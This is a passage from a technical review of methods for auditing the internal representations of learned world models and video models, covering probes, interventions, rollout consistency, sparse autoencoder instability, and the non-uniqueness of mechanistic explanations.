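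Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state uses the pendulum's energy. A linear probe decoded the energy with an R² of 1.00. They then took pairs of states and overwrote the energy reading in one with the value from the other. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have shifted in line with the difference between the two values, but the correlation between the shift and the difference was −0.01. The result was similar in a pretrained 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow, where a probe decoded kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92 but the correlation was 0.06.

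When this kind of edit has no effect, the network may still use the quantity, because it may hold several copies and the edit changed only one. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their method underestimates use for this reason. However, they also saw no effect when they overwrote up to 16 dimensions at once, which makes this explanation less likely.

They also argue that the same direction starts to matter when the training objective rewards the quantity. Their pendulum evidence for this is weaker because it describes a new output layer rather than the original model. They froze the features and trained that layer to compute something equivalent to the energy, so it is unsurprising that the layer responded when they changed the energy reading.

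The practical danger is clearest in another of their experiments, which used twelve models and a task with a misleading shortcut in the training data. A probe decoded the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, so an auditor who relied only on probes would have approved them all. But six of the models relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy outside the training distribution was 0.14, compared with 1.00 for the other six.

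### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by computing an answer that the model itself does not represent. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. For the robot's world model, an auditor could divide the table into 100 squares, give each square a random number, and train a probe to predict the number of the square where the cup is standing. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these numbers. If the probe learns them nearly as well as it learns the cup's distance from the person, it is powerful enough to construct answers from whatever the latents contain. Its success with the distance would then be weak evidence of how the model organizes its latents.

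The choice of probe can greatly change the result. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not. With a linear probe on V-JEPA, a large video model, they classified both videos correctly in 47.5% of pairs. This rose to 87.7% when the probe was a small neural network, and to 95.0% with a probe that could compare different moments in the video.

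They then retrained their strongest probe on shuffled labels, and its accuracy on single videos fell from 97.3% to 50.6%. This drop is evidence against a leak between the training and test data. But the test is a weaker check than a control task, because they randomized only the training labels. Any probe trained on random labels and scored on the true ones will do about as well as guessing, however powerful it is.

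Punzo and colleagues also altered the videos to test what the probe relied on. Shuffling the frames lowered the strongest V-JEPA score by 23 percentage points, and repeating a single frame lowered it by 84, so the probe had mostly relied on information that unfolds over time. On another benchmark, IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames made no difference to the score of the same kind of probe on a later model, V-JEPA 2.1, so that probe did not rely on the order of events.

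### Interventions, from Othello to world models

Control tasks test the probe, but to find out whether the model uses a quantity, an auditor has to change the model's representation of it. In the best-known example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on sequences of Othello moves. Nonlinear probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. Liao and Cao list this among the studies that combine probes with interventions to argue that a model uses the state it has learned.

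The first probes on Othello-GPT had to be nonlinear because they were trained to classify each piece as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that linear probes work well if they classify each piece by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. The model had encoded the board linearly, but the first auditors missed this because they probed for color instead of ownership.

The Othello experiment is convincing because the researchers checked how the edit changed the model's own predictions. Some later work measures mainly the effect on a probe. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a probe on a small version of the world model DreamerV3 and found a direction in its hidden state that tracks how often the model has recently been surprised. Removing this direction changed the probe's score by 0.586, far more than removing any of 50 random directions, but the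 score was bound to change because the probe reads that direction. The change persisted over later steps, so the model carries the signal forward. But the error in the model's next-step predictions did not clearly change in any of five training runs, and Aadithiyan concludes that the signal is not the mechanism behind the model's short-term accuracy.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a better standard. An edit has to change the intended quantity without corrupting the rest of the state, and it has to produce the intended rollout. The result also has to differ from the results of no edit, a random edit, and an edit aimed at the wrong target. For the robot, editing the latent state to move the person half a meter should shift the person's predicted position by half a meter and leave the cup's unchanged, unless the two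 interact.

### When is a latent world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, applied probes and rollout comparisons to three well-known world models. They begin by defining what a good result would be. Let W be the world's own transition function, so that the state z and the command a lead to the next state W(z, a). As before, h is the map from the true state to the learned latents, and T is the model's transition function. A latent world model is faithful if

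- T(h(z), a) = h(W(z, a)) for every state and command, and
- no two different states have the same latents.

The first condition means that predicting in latent space gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. The second means that the latents have lost no information. A faithful model can still have thoroughly mixed latents, because scrambling them with an invertible φ, as in the opening section, leaves both conditions true.

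Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. Let p be the latents that the model predicts after H steps, and let q be the latents that the encoder produces from what actually happened. Summing over test episodes,

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖p − q‖² / Σ‖q − q̄‖²,

where q̄ is the average of q. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon. Predicting the average every time scores 0%, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

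LRC can be high even when a model doesn't track the person. A model that leaves the person out of its latents altogether can score 100%, since it only has to predict the arm and the cup. The formula also weights each latent in proportion to its variance, so if the person accounts for 2% of the total variance and the model only ever predicts the person's average position, LRC can still be 98%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to check the second condition, although good decoding supports that condition without proving it.

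### Three deliberate faults

Before testing any learned model, the researchers gave the planner the true simulator as its world model and added increasing amounts of noise to it in three different ways. The task was CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart along a rail to swing a pole upright and balance it.

| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
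| Noisy transitions; latents equal the true state | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy transitions; latents are an invertible scramble of the state | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Exact transitions; noisy encoder | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first case, both probes gave the model a perfect score while its predictions got steadily worse. A better probe of this kind would not have detected the fault, because it reads the encoding of a real observation and the fault was in the transition function. In the second case, the linear probe wrongly indicated a fault. The latents contained the whole state, and the transitions were exact until the researchers added noise, but a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latents, which could not undo the scrambling.

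In the third case, small encoder errors grow as the rollout continues, so LRC drops sharply while the probe results still look good. The controller can tolerate these errors because it replans from a fresh observation after each action. A low LRC is therefore a sign that long predictions are unreliable, but it does not show which part of the model is at fault or that the robot will fail at its task.

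### DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM

Of the three world models, DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but does not reconstruct observations. LeWM, a JEPA introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns from pixels without rewards. Its training combines a loss for predicting the next representation with SIGReg, the regularizer from LeJEPA. *LeWorldModel* reports that probes find meaningful physical structure in the model's latents.

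Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a single pole) and Reacher (moving a two-joint arm to a target). For each task, they trained one version on the simulator's true state and another on images, with four random seeds per version, for a total of 72 trained models. The tasks are deliberately easy, with states described by three to six numbers, so a model that fails on them is unlikely to do well at a table with a robot and a person.

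For the audit, they recorded 1,000 new episodes of 100 steps each, using random actions that covered a wide range of states. They trained a nonlinear probe for each physical quantity on 80% of the episodes and tested it on the rest. They expressed its error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, so 0% is perfect and 100% means the latents were no help.

Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions and were similar whether the model had learned from states or images. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than models trained on states. This is expected, since a single image does not show speed, but it matters for safety. If a person walks toward the gripper at 1.5 meters per second and the model encodes 1.2, a position probe may show no error, but one second later the model will place the person 30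 centimeters farther away than they are.

Rollouts were less accurate than expected from the position probes. With images as input, LRC fell quickly and approached the score of a baseline that predicts no change. On CartPole, LRC after 10 steps was 96.7% for LeWM, 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 29.6% for TD-MPC2. When the researchers decoded the predicted latents into pole angles, all three models had drifted from the real trajectory within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time.

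The controllers built on DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still solved the tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on rewards allows shortcuts, or that the networks that choose actions and estimate their value contain predictive information that the transition function lacks. In some of their CartPole results, the measures differ widely.

| Model and input | Reward | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Velocity error |
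|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 871 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 878 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| LeWM, true state | 757 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 865 | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 195 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% |

In the last two rows, both models received the true velocities along with an image, and probes decoded those velocities almost perfectly. TD-MPC2 earned a high reward even though its 30-step predictions were hardly better than guessing the average, while LeWM predicted well but failed the task. Choosing a world model for a verifier by reward would therefore have wrongly favored TD-MPC2, the worse predictor.

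The velocity experiment identified part of the cause of the bad rollouts. True velocities raised TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8% when the model saw three images, but did not help DreamerV3. In another test, the researchers passed the complete CartPole state through an invertible scrambling network before giving it to the models. LeWM solved the task with one layer of scrambling, when its position error was about 0.5%, and failed with two, when the error was just over 1.5%. Both errors would count as excellent in a probing study. The scrambled input still contained all the information LeWM needed, so the failure was a learning problem.

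Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modeling the environment. This is too strong, because in their own table LeWM with true states as input has an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, very small velocity errors and a reward that meets the paper's success threshold of 700. The claim fits the models trained on images much better.

The comparison between models is also not quite fair. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random policy as the test episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from data they collected while getting better at the task. Some of the poor LRC of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may therefore come from unfamiliar states. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between states and images within one model, and a safety engineer would still want to know about errors in unfamiliar states. LeWM's rewards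 also need care because they depend partly on a probe trained on true states. Its planner worked best when it used that probe to score predicted latents.

### An audit of two large video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) audited much larger models on more varied material. They studied the encoders of V-JEPA 2, which is a JEPA for video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. They trained a separate probe at every layer, which also shows where in the network the information becomes available.

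The first test used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes on the early layers were right about 50% of the time, which is roughly chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined, so an auditor who probed only the final layer would have underestimated the model.

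For finer measurements, Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became readable only around the same point as before, a third of the way through the model. The researchers then blocked attention between nearby patches of the video in the layers around that point. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at recognizing still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. Blocking only the attention between nearby moments reduced accuracy on the impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%. These layers clearly help build the representation of motion, but the scores still come from probes, so they don't establish whether the model uses that representation.

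They also tried to change the direction of motion inside V-JEPA 2. When they edited the activations along the directions read by one to five probes, the decoded motion was still more than 50 degrees from the target on average. With 20 probes, the average error fell to 11.9 degrees, from 82.9 degrees before the edit. Each probe reads two dimensions, so this was a coordinated change across about 40 of the 1,024 dimensions. An engineer could monitor the direction of motion with one linear probe but could not correct it by adjusting one latent.

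This is better evidence than Aadithiyan's, because the probe that scored the edits was trained on different videos and was not used to make the edits. But the evidence still comes from a probe. Joseph and colleagues did not test whether V-JEPA 2's own predictor would predict the ball rolling in the new direction, which is the kind of test the Othello researchers ran for moves. They also ran no rollouts with commands, so their audit covers what the encoder represents and does not measure how well the model predicts.

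### Concepts and states that nobody tested

An auditor who tests for a list of quantities learns only about the quantities on that list. The surprise signal that Aadithiyan found lies almost entirely outside the 50 directions in which the hidden state varies most, so anyone who searched only those directions would have missed it. Sparse autoencoders can propose features without a list, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Liao and Cao found a feature that correlated at 0.84 with the conserved quantity they were studying, and they could recognize it because they already had that quantity to compare it with.

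*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that many parts of an advanced AI system would need to look things up in its world model, which would favor a consistent format for every concept. An auditor who worked out that format could then read the whole model. Joseph and colleagues found evidence against such a format in V-JEPA 2. The directions that probes use to read motion overlapped with those used to spot impossible events no more than random directions do. This doesn't refute the essay, which says a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems, but today's auditors cannot assume a shared format.

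An audit's results also depend on which videos it uses. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 to tell possible events from impossible ones in IntPhys 2, which has more complex and varied scenes than the original IntPhys. The probes did about as well as guessing at every layer, although probes for camera motion on the same models scored above 90, where guessing scores 50. An auditor who had tested only the original IntPhys would have concluded that these models can reliably tell possible events from impossible ones.

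Auditors can reach different conclusions from the same benchmark. Punzo and colleagues also used linear probes on IntPhys 2, and their probes ranked both possible clips above both impossible ones in 38.6% of scenes for V-JEPA 2 and 51.0% for VideoMAE-v2, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The results probably differ because Punzo and colleagues compared clips within a scene, while Musa and colleagues scored clips from all scenes together, where differences between the settings can hide a weak signal.

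A low average error can hide large errors in the states that matter most. In CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that prediction errors grew at high speeds, whether the models had learned from states or from images. Suppose a probe locates the person with an average error of 1.5 centimeters. The error could be 1 centimeter in the 99% of frames where the person is standing still and 50 centimeters in the 1% where the person lunges toward the gripper.

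## Why an audit may not give a unique answer

Recording more states, including rare ones, would fix some of the audit failures described so far, but many explanations could still fit the same model. Two auditors could examine the same frozen world model with the same recordings and reach incompatible explanations of how it works internally, both of which pass every standard check. Training has a similar ambiguity, because many models fit the same data.

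### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this ambiguity in a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An auditor would want to know which of these the network uses, and which neurons carry out each step.

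One way to audit a network is to look first for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the behavior by itself. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subset by deleting everything outside it and running the rest on test inputs. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then, layer by layer, they listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

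A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows where these interpretations come from. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, an auditor has to choose a threshold between "off" and "on". The neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1" if the threshold is below the middle level, and XOR if it is above. Both choices give a consistent account of the whole circuit. Even with the lower threshold, the auditor can describe the neuron as an OR gate on two earlier neurons or as a copy of one of them. These descriptions differ only for a combination of values that the earlier neurons never produce.

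The other approach starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for neurons that match its intermediate steps. The standard test is an interchange intervention. The auditor runs the network on one input and records some activations, then runs it on a second input with the recorded activations pasted in. The auditor makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the first network and found 159 mappings onto neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

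Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one algorithm assigns OR and "not both" to a pair of neurons, while another assigns "neither" and AND to the same pair. These are the same algorithm with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The counts also include circuits that aren't minimal, so a working circuit could be counted again with a superfluous connection added. But other differences are real. In the same network, either of two neurons could serve as the OR gate, so an engineer who wanted to disable that step would need to know whether to change one or both.

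As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one mapping.

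Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. We can't extrapolate the counts to a world model, because its much larger size would tend to increase the number of explanations, while having to predict many things at once would tend to reduce it. The explanation was still ambiguous in one larger network, which Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

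### Redundant pathways and extra experiments

Redundancy is one source of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example, adapted here to the robot. Suppose latents A and B both switch on when a person is within reach, and the world model predicts that the arm will stop if either is on. Deleting either one and keeping the other changes none of the model's predictions, so "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all reproduce its behavior. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out "both", but no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them, because they play identical roles.

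One more kind of experiment settles the question. When the auditor switches A on with nobody within reach, the model predicts a stop. The explanation "B alone" gets this wrong because it leaves out A. Switching B on rules out "A alone" in the same way, so only "both" remains. More generally, if at least one explanation fits the model exactly, adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that do.

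Auditors can run experiments that are unavailable to developers who want identifiable training. Nobody can send a passer-by to random positions, but an auditor can set any latent in a frozen model to any value, as often as necessary. It is hard to know which experiments to run, though, because a backup pathway in a large model may become active only in certain situations. Interchange interventions distinguish between the explanations in the two-latent example, but 159 mappings passed the same test in the XOR network.

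When the explanations themselves are too flexible, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends restricting the kinds of explanation the auditor will accept.

### A flexible enough map can find any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the need for a restriction most clearly. It studies alignment maps, which are invertible functions that rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. One block of the new coordinates stands for a variable in the algorithm. To test the match, the auditor swaps that block between two inputs, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Most auditors use linear maps, but the definition of a match also allows non-linear ones.

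If the map can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove that every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as digital images can.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
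- The network solves the task.

None of these shows how the network solves the task. The theorem holds because each layer still contains enough information to tell which input the network received, so the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input, works out the algorithm's variable, and writes it into the chosen block. After a swap, the inverse map can pick activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map itself computes the algorithm, while the network may compute something else. An auditor with such a map could appear to find any correct method of predicting collisions in any network that predicts them.

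Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task at all. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people and described one giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. A flexible map reached an IIA of 100% for randomly initialized models of every size, although these models had learned nothing.

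With linear maps, IIA in the largest model rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. This suggests that linear maps are the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

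An auditor who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the model encodes non-linearly, as in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's scrambled latents. But allowing any map can lead the auditor to find variables that the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that an auditor could learn one from limited data or that the learned map would work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names absent from its training data, its IIA was low. Testing on new cases is therefore useful, but the choice of cases matters, because the same kind of map had passed an ordinary test on new sentences. For the robot, an auditor should hold out entire rooms and people as well as individual recordings.

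An auditor therefore needs to choose which maps to accept before looking at the results, and needs a reason for that choice other than a high score. An identifiability theorem can provide one. If a scene met the conditions that Klindt and colleagues set out for LeJEPA, the true latents would be a rotation of the learned ones, so a linear map would be the right choice. Without a theorem, an auditor can at least report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible, and compare the scores with those from an untrained network.

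### Testing an audit on an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. An auditor can use untrained networks to check for similar false findings. The auditor gives the same architecture random weights many times, repeats the whole audit on each copy, and counts how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained model. Twenty copies are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

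The paper applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activations of a Pythia model. Trained layers gave better predictions than random ones, but much of the model's apparent map of the world was already in its input representations of the place names, which gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them.

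Comparing the trained model with random ones would be just as useful for a world model, because a camera image already contains a lot of information about where objects are. The comparison can show that an explanation has nothing to do with training, but it can't show which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained model much better than they fit random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders change with the random seed

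Auditors who don't want to test a fixed list of quantities can use a sparse autoencoder to propose features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether it would propose the same features twice. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

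Two runs of the auditing tool on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Two runs on a much smaller Pythia model, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Both runs in each pair audited the same model, so all the disagreement came from the auditing tool.

Some of the features without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. An auditor who used the other seed would have missed it. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher when the training method penalized total activation than when it kept a fixed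 number of features active (the TopK method).

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Around 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The features were more reproducible than those in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably in part because each autoencoder had fewer of them.

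The stable features also mattered more to the autoencoder's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones, using four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Deleting the unstable features had little effect on how well the autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next word from the reconstruction. Deleting the stable ones did much more damage. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

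Together, the unstable features covered similar subspaces in different runs, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a synthetic example of 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but learned different directions within it. The 45-degree rotation of the cup and the person created the same ambiguity, because the two variables spanned a plane that had no preferred axes.

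The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear. Its unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown one way instability can arise but have not proved that it explains every unstable feature.

If individual features change between seeds but their subspace doesn't, an auditor can still report the subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built a dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. On an untrained GPT-2, most of the stability disappeared, but the automatic explanations could still score highly, so stability was the better way to detect that the network had learned nothing.

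A feature that appears with every random seed can still be misinterpreted, because every seed could produce the same mixture of cup and person. A feature for a person lunging toward the gripper would rarely be active, so its average effect could be small even if it is important. Standard sparse autoencoders have no theorem guaranteeing which features they recover, although researchers have designed versions that do.

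### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not always matter. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the system, even if another would do equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

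In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on networks that are close to world models: they solve equations for heat, waves and fluids. They found features that tracked physical quantities with correlations of up to 0.951. When they removed one of these features from the network's hidden state, the change in the predicted solution was 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than when they removed a component found by older statistical methods. This helps an engineer find the part of a network that handles a shock wave, even if another seed would have divided up the features differently.

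How much uniqueness an audit needs depends on its use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs the true variables only up to a linear map and a shift. Steering a model toward some behavior may require only the right block of latents, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires each variable separately. For the robot, an alarm that sounds when a person comes close can use either of two redundant latents, but an engineer who wants to remove the model's information about the person has to find both.

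Nanda and colleagues took the pragmatic view in 2025, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, who include Klindt, object that this approach has a problem when the tasks differ from the cases that matter. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Liao and Cao's twelve models are another example, since six relied on a shortcut that the probe did not reveal.

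So a safety engineer can accept several surviving explanations as long as they agree about the cases that matter. If "A alone" and "B alone" both predict that the arm will stop for a person in every situation the robot could face, the choice between them is harmless. But if glare on the camera can switch off A but not B, they make different predictions about whether the robot will notice someone in bright sunlight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. That list would be long even for the XOR network, so in practice an auditor would have to search it for conflicting predictions about safety.

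### Matching claims to evidence

Many disputes about audits arise because people claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, but the same distinctions apply to the robot's world model.

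| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes the person's position | The latents contain this information in scenes like those tested | The model uses the information |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the latents from a few features | These features describe the latents compactly | These are the only correct features |
| Overwriting some latents changes the predicted motion | Changing them affects predictions, on average, in the tested scenes | These latents are necessary, or are the only ones involved |
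| Overwriting latents changes the prediction for one recorded near miss | This edit would have changed this prediction | The same edit would work in other scenes |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Much of the ambiguity came from ordinary words. For example, a researcher who has trained a probe may write that a layer "encodes" a concept, and readers may conclude that the model uses that concept in its computation.

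Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A high score shows that an explanation is consistent with the model, but other explanations may have the same score. None of the ten prominent papers they examined had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, and five treated a good score as causal evidence without stating what else had to be true. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would seldom mention one.

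Lin and Liu want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. For an experiment that overwrites the person's position, one assumption is that the edit doesn't activate a pathway the model never uses on real images. An auditor could test this by copying in the latents from a real image of the person standing elsewhere and checking whether the prediction changes in the same way.

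Joshi, Mueller and colleagues are somewhat too pessimistic when they call counterfactuals largely unverifiable. An auditor can save the latents of a frozen world model at any moment, change one, and run the model again with the same random numbers to see what it would have predicted. But nobody can rerun the real scene to find out whether a person in it would have stepped back.

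## Recovering identifiable variables from a model already trained

Identifiability theory can also help after training. A theorem about a training criterion applies to every model that minimizes it, whether or not the model's developers knew of the theorem. If the theorem shows that the learned variables match the true ones up to an unknown rotation, an auditor can search for that rotation.

### Choosing the rotation with the sparsest dependence

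DSReg, the method by Zheng and colleagues, searches for that rotation without labels or retraining. It starts from a frozen encoder with output h = Qz, where z contains the true latents and Q is an unknown rotation or reflection. LeJEPA's theorem gives this form for a Gaussian world. As the 45-degree example showed, Q cannot be recovered from the distribution of Gaussian latents alone, so DSReg also uses the images.

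1. **Whiten the latents.** DSReg rescales the latents so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. If the encoder had recovered independent standard Gaussian latents only up to a general linear map, this step would reduce the map to a rotation.

2. **Measure how the image depends on each latent.** DSReg picks a few hundred recorded states or fewer. Around each one, it collects the recordings with the most similar latents and fits a linear regression from changes in the latents to changes in the pixels. This gives a table of slopes B, with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent. The regression needs more neighbors than there are latents, and the recommended number for 20 latents is 30.

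3. **Search over rotations.** Rotating the latents by R turns the table into BRᵀ. DSReg chooses the R that makes the sum of the absolute slopes as small as possible, averaged over the chosen states.

4. **Rotate the latents.** The encoder itself stays the same, and a linear probe works as well as before, because a rotation loses no information.

For example, a pixel at the edge of the cup might have a slope of 1 for the cup's position and 0 for the person's, so its absolute slopes add up to 1. In the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂, the same pixel has two slopes of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The sum increases by the same amount for a pixel at the edge of the person, so the search favors the unmixed latents.

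### Why mixing leaves a trace

The proof counts links between latents and pixels instead of adding up slopes. A latent's footprint is the set of pixels it affects in some range of states. Zheng and colleagues assume that no two latents have exactly the same footprint and that effects on a pixel do not cancel when a rotation combines latents.

Even when the footprints differ, counting links can fail to distinguish the original variables from rotated ones, because effects can cancel. Suppose one pixel has brightness z₁ + z₂ and another has brightness z₂, which makes three links. In the rotated coordinates, the first pixel depends only on u₂ and the second depends on both u₁ and u₂, so there are again three links. The cancellation occurs because the first pixel always responds to the cup and the person in the same proportion. If that proportion varies from state to state, no single rotation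 can cancel the effect of u₁ on the pixel in every state.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much variation this takes by blending linear and nonlinear pixels. Purely linear pixels led to the wrong rotation. The MCC passed 0.9 at a nonlinear share of about 10% and leveled off near its maximum at about 35%.

If both conditions hold, a rotation that mixes latents always adds links:

- Without cancellation, the footprint of a mixed latent is the union of the footprints of the true latents in it.
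- A rotation is invertible, so each mixed latent can be paired with a different true latent that it contains. Its footprint is at least as large as its partner's.
- Among the true latents involved, pick one whose footprint doesn't contain any of the others. Its mixed partner also contains some other latent, which must affect at least one additional pixel. The total is therefore strictly larger.

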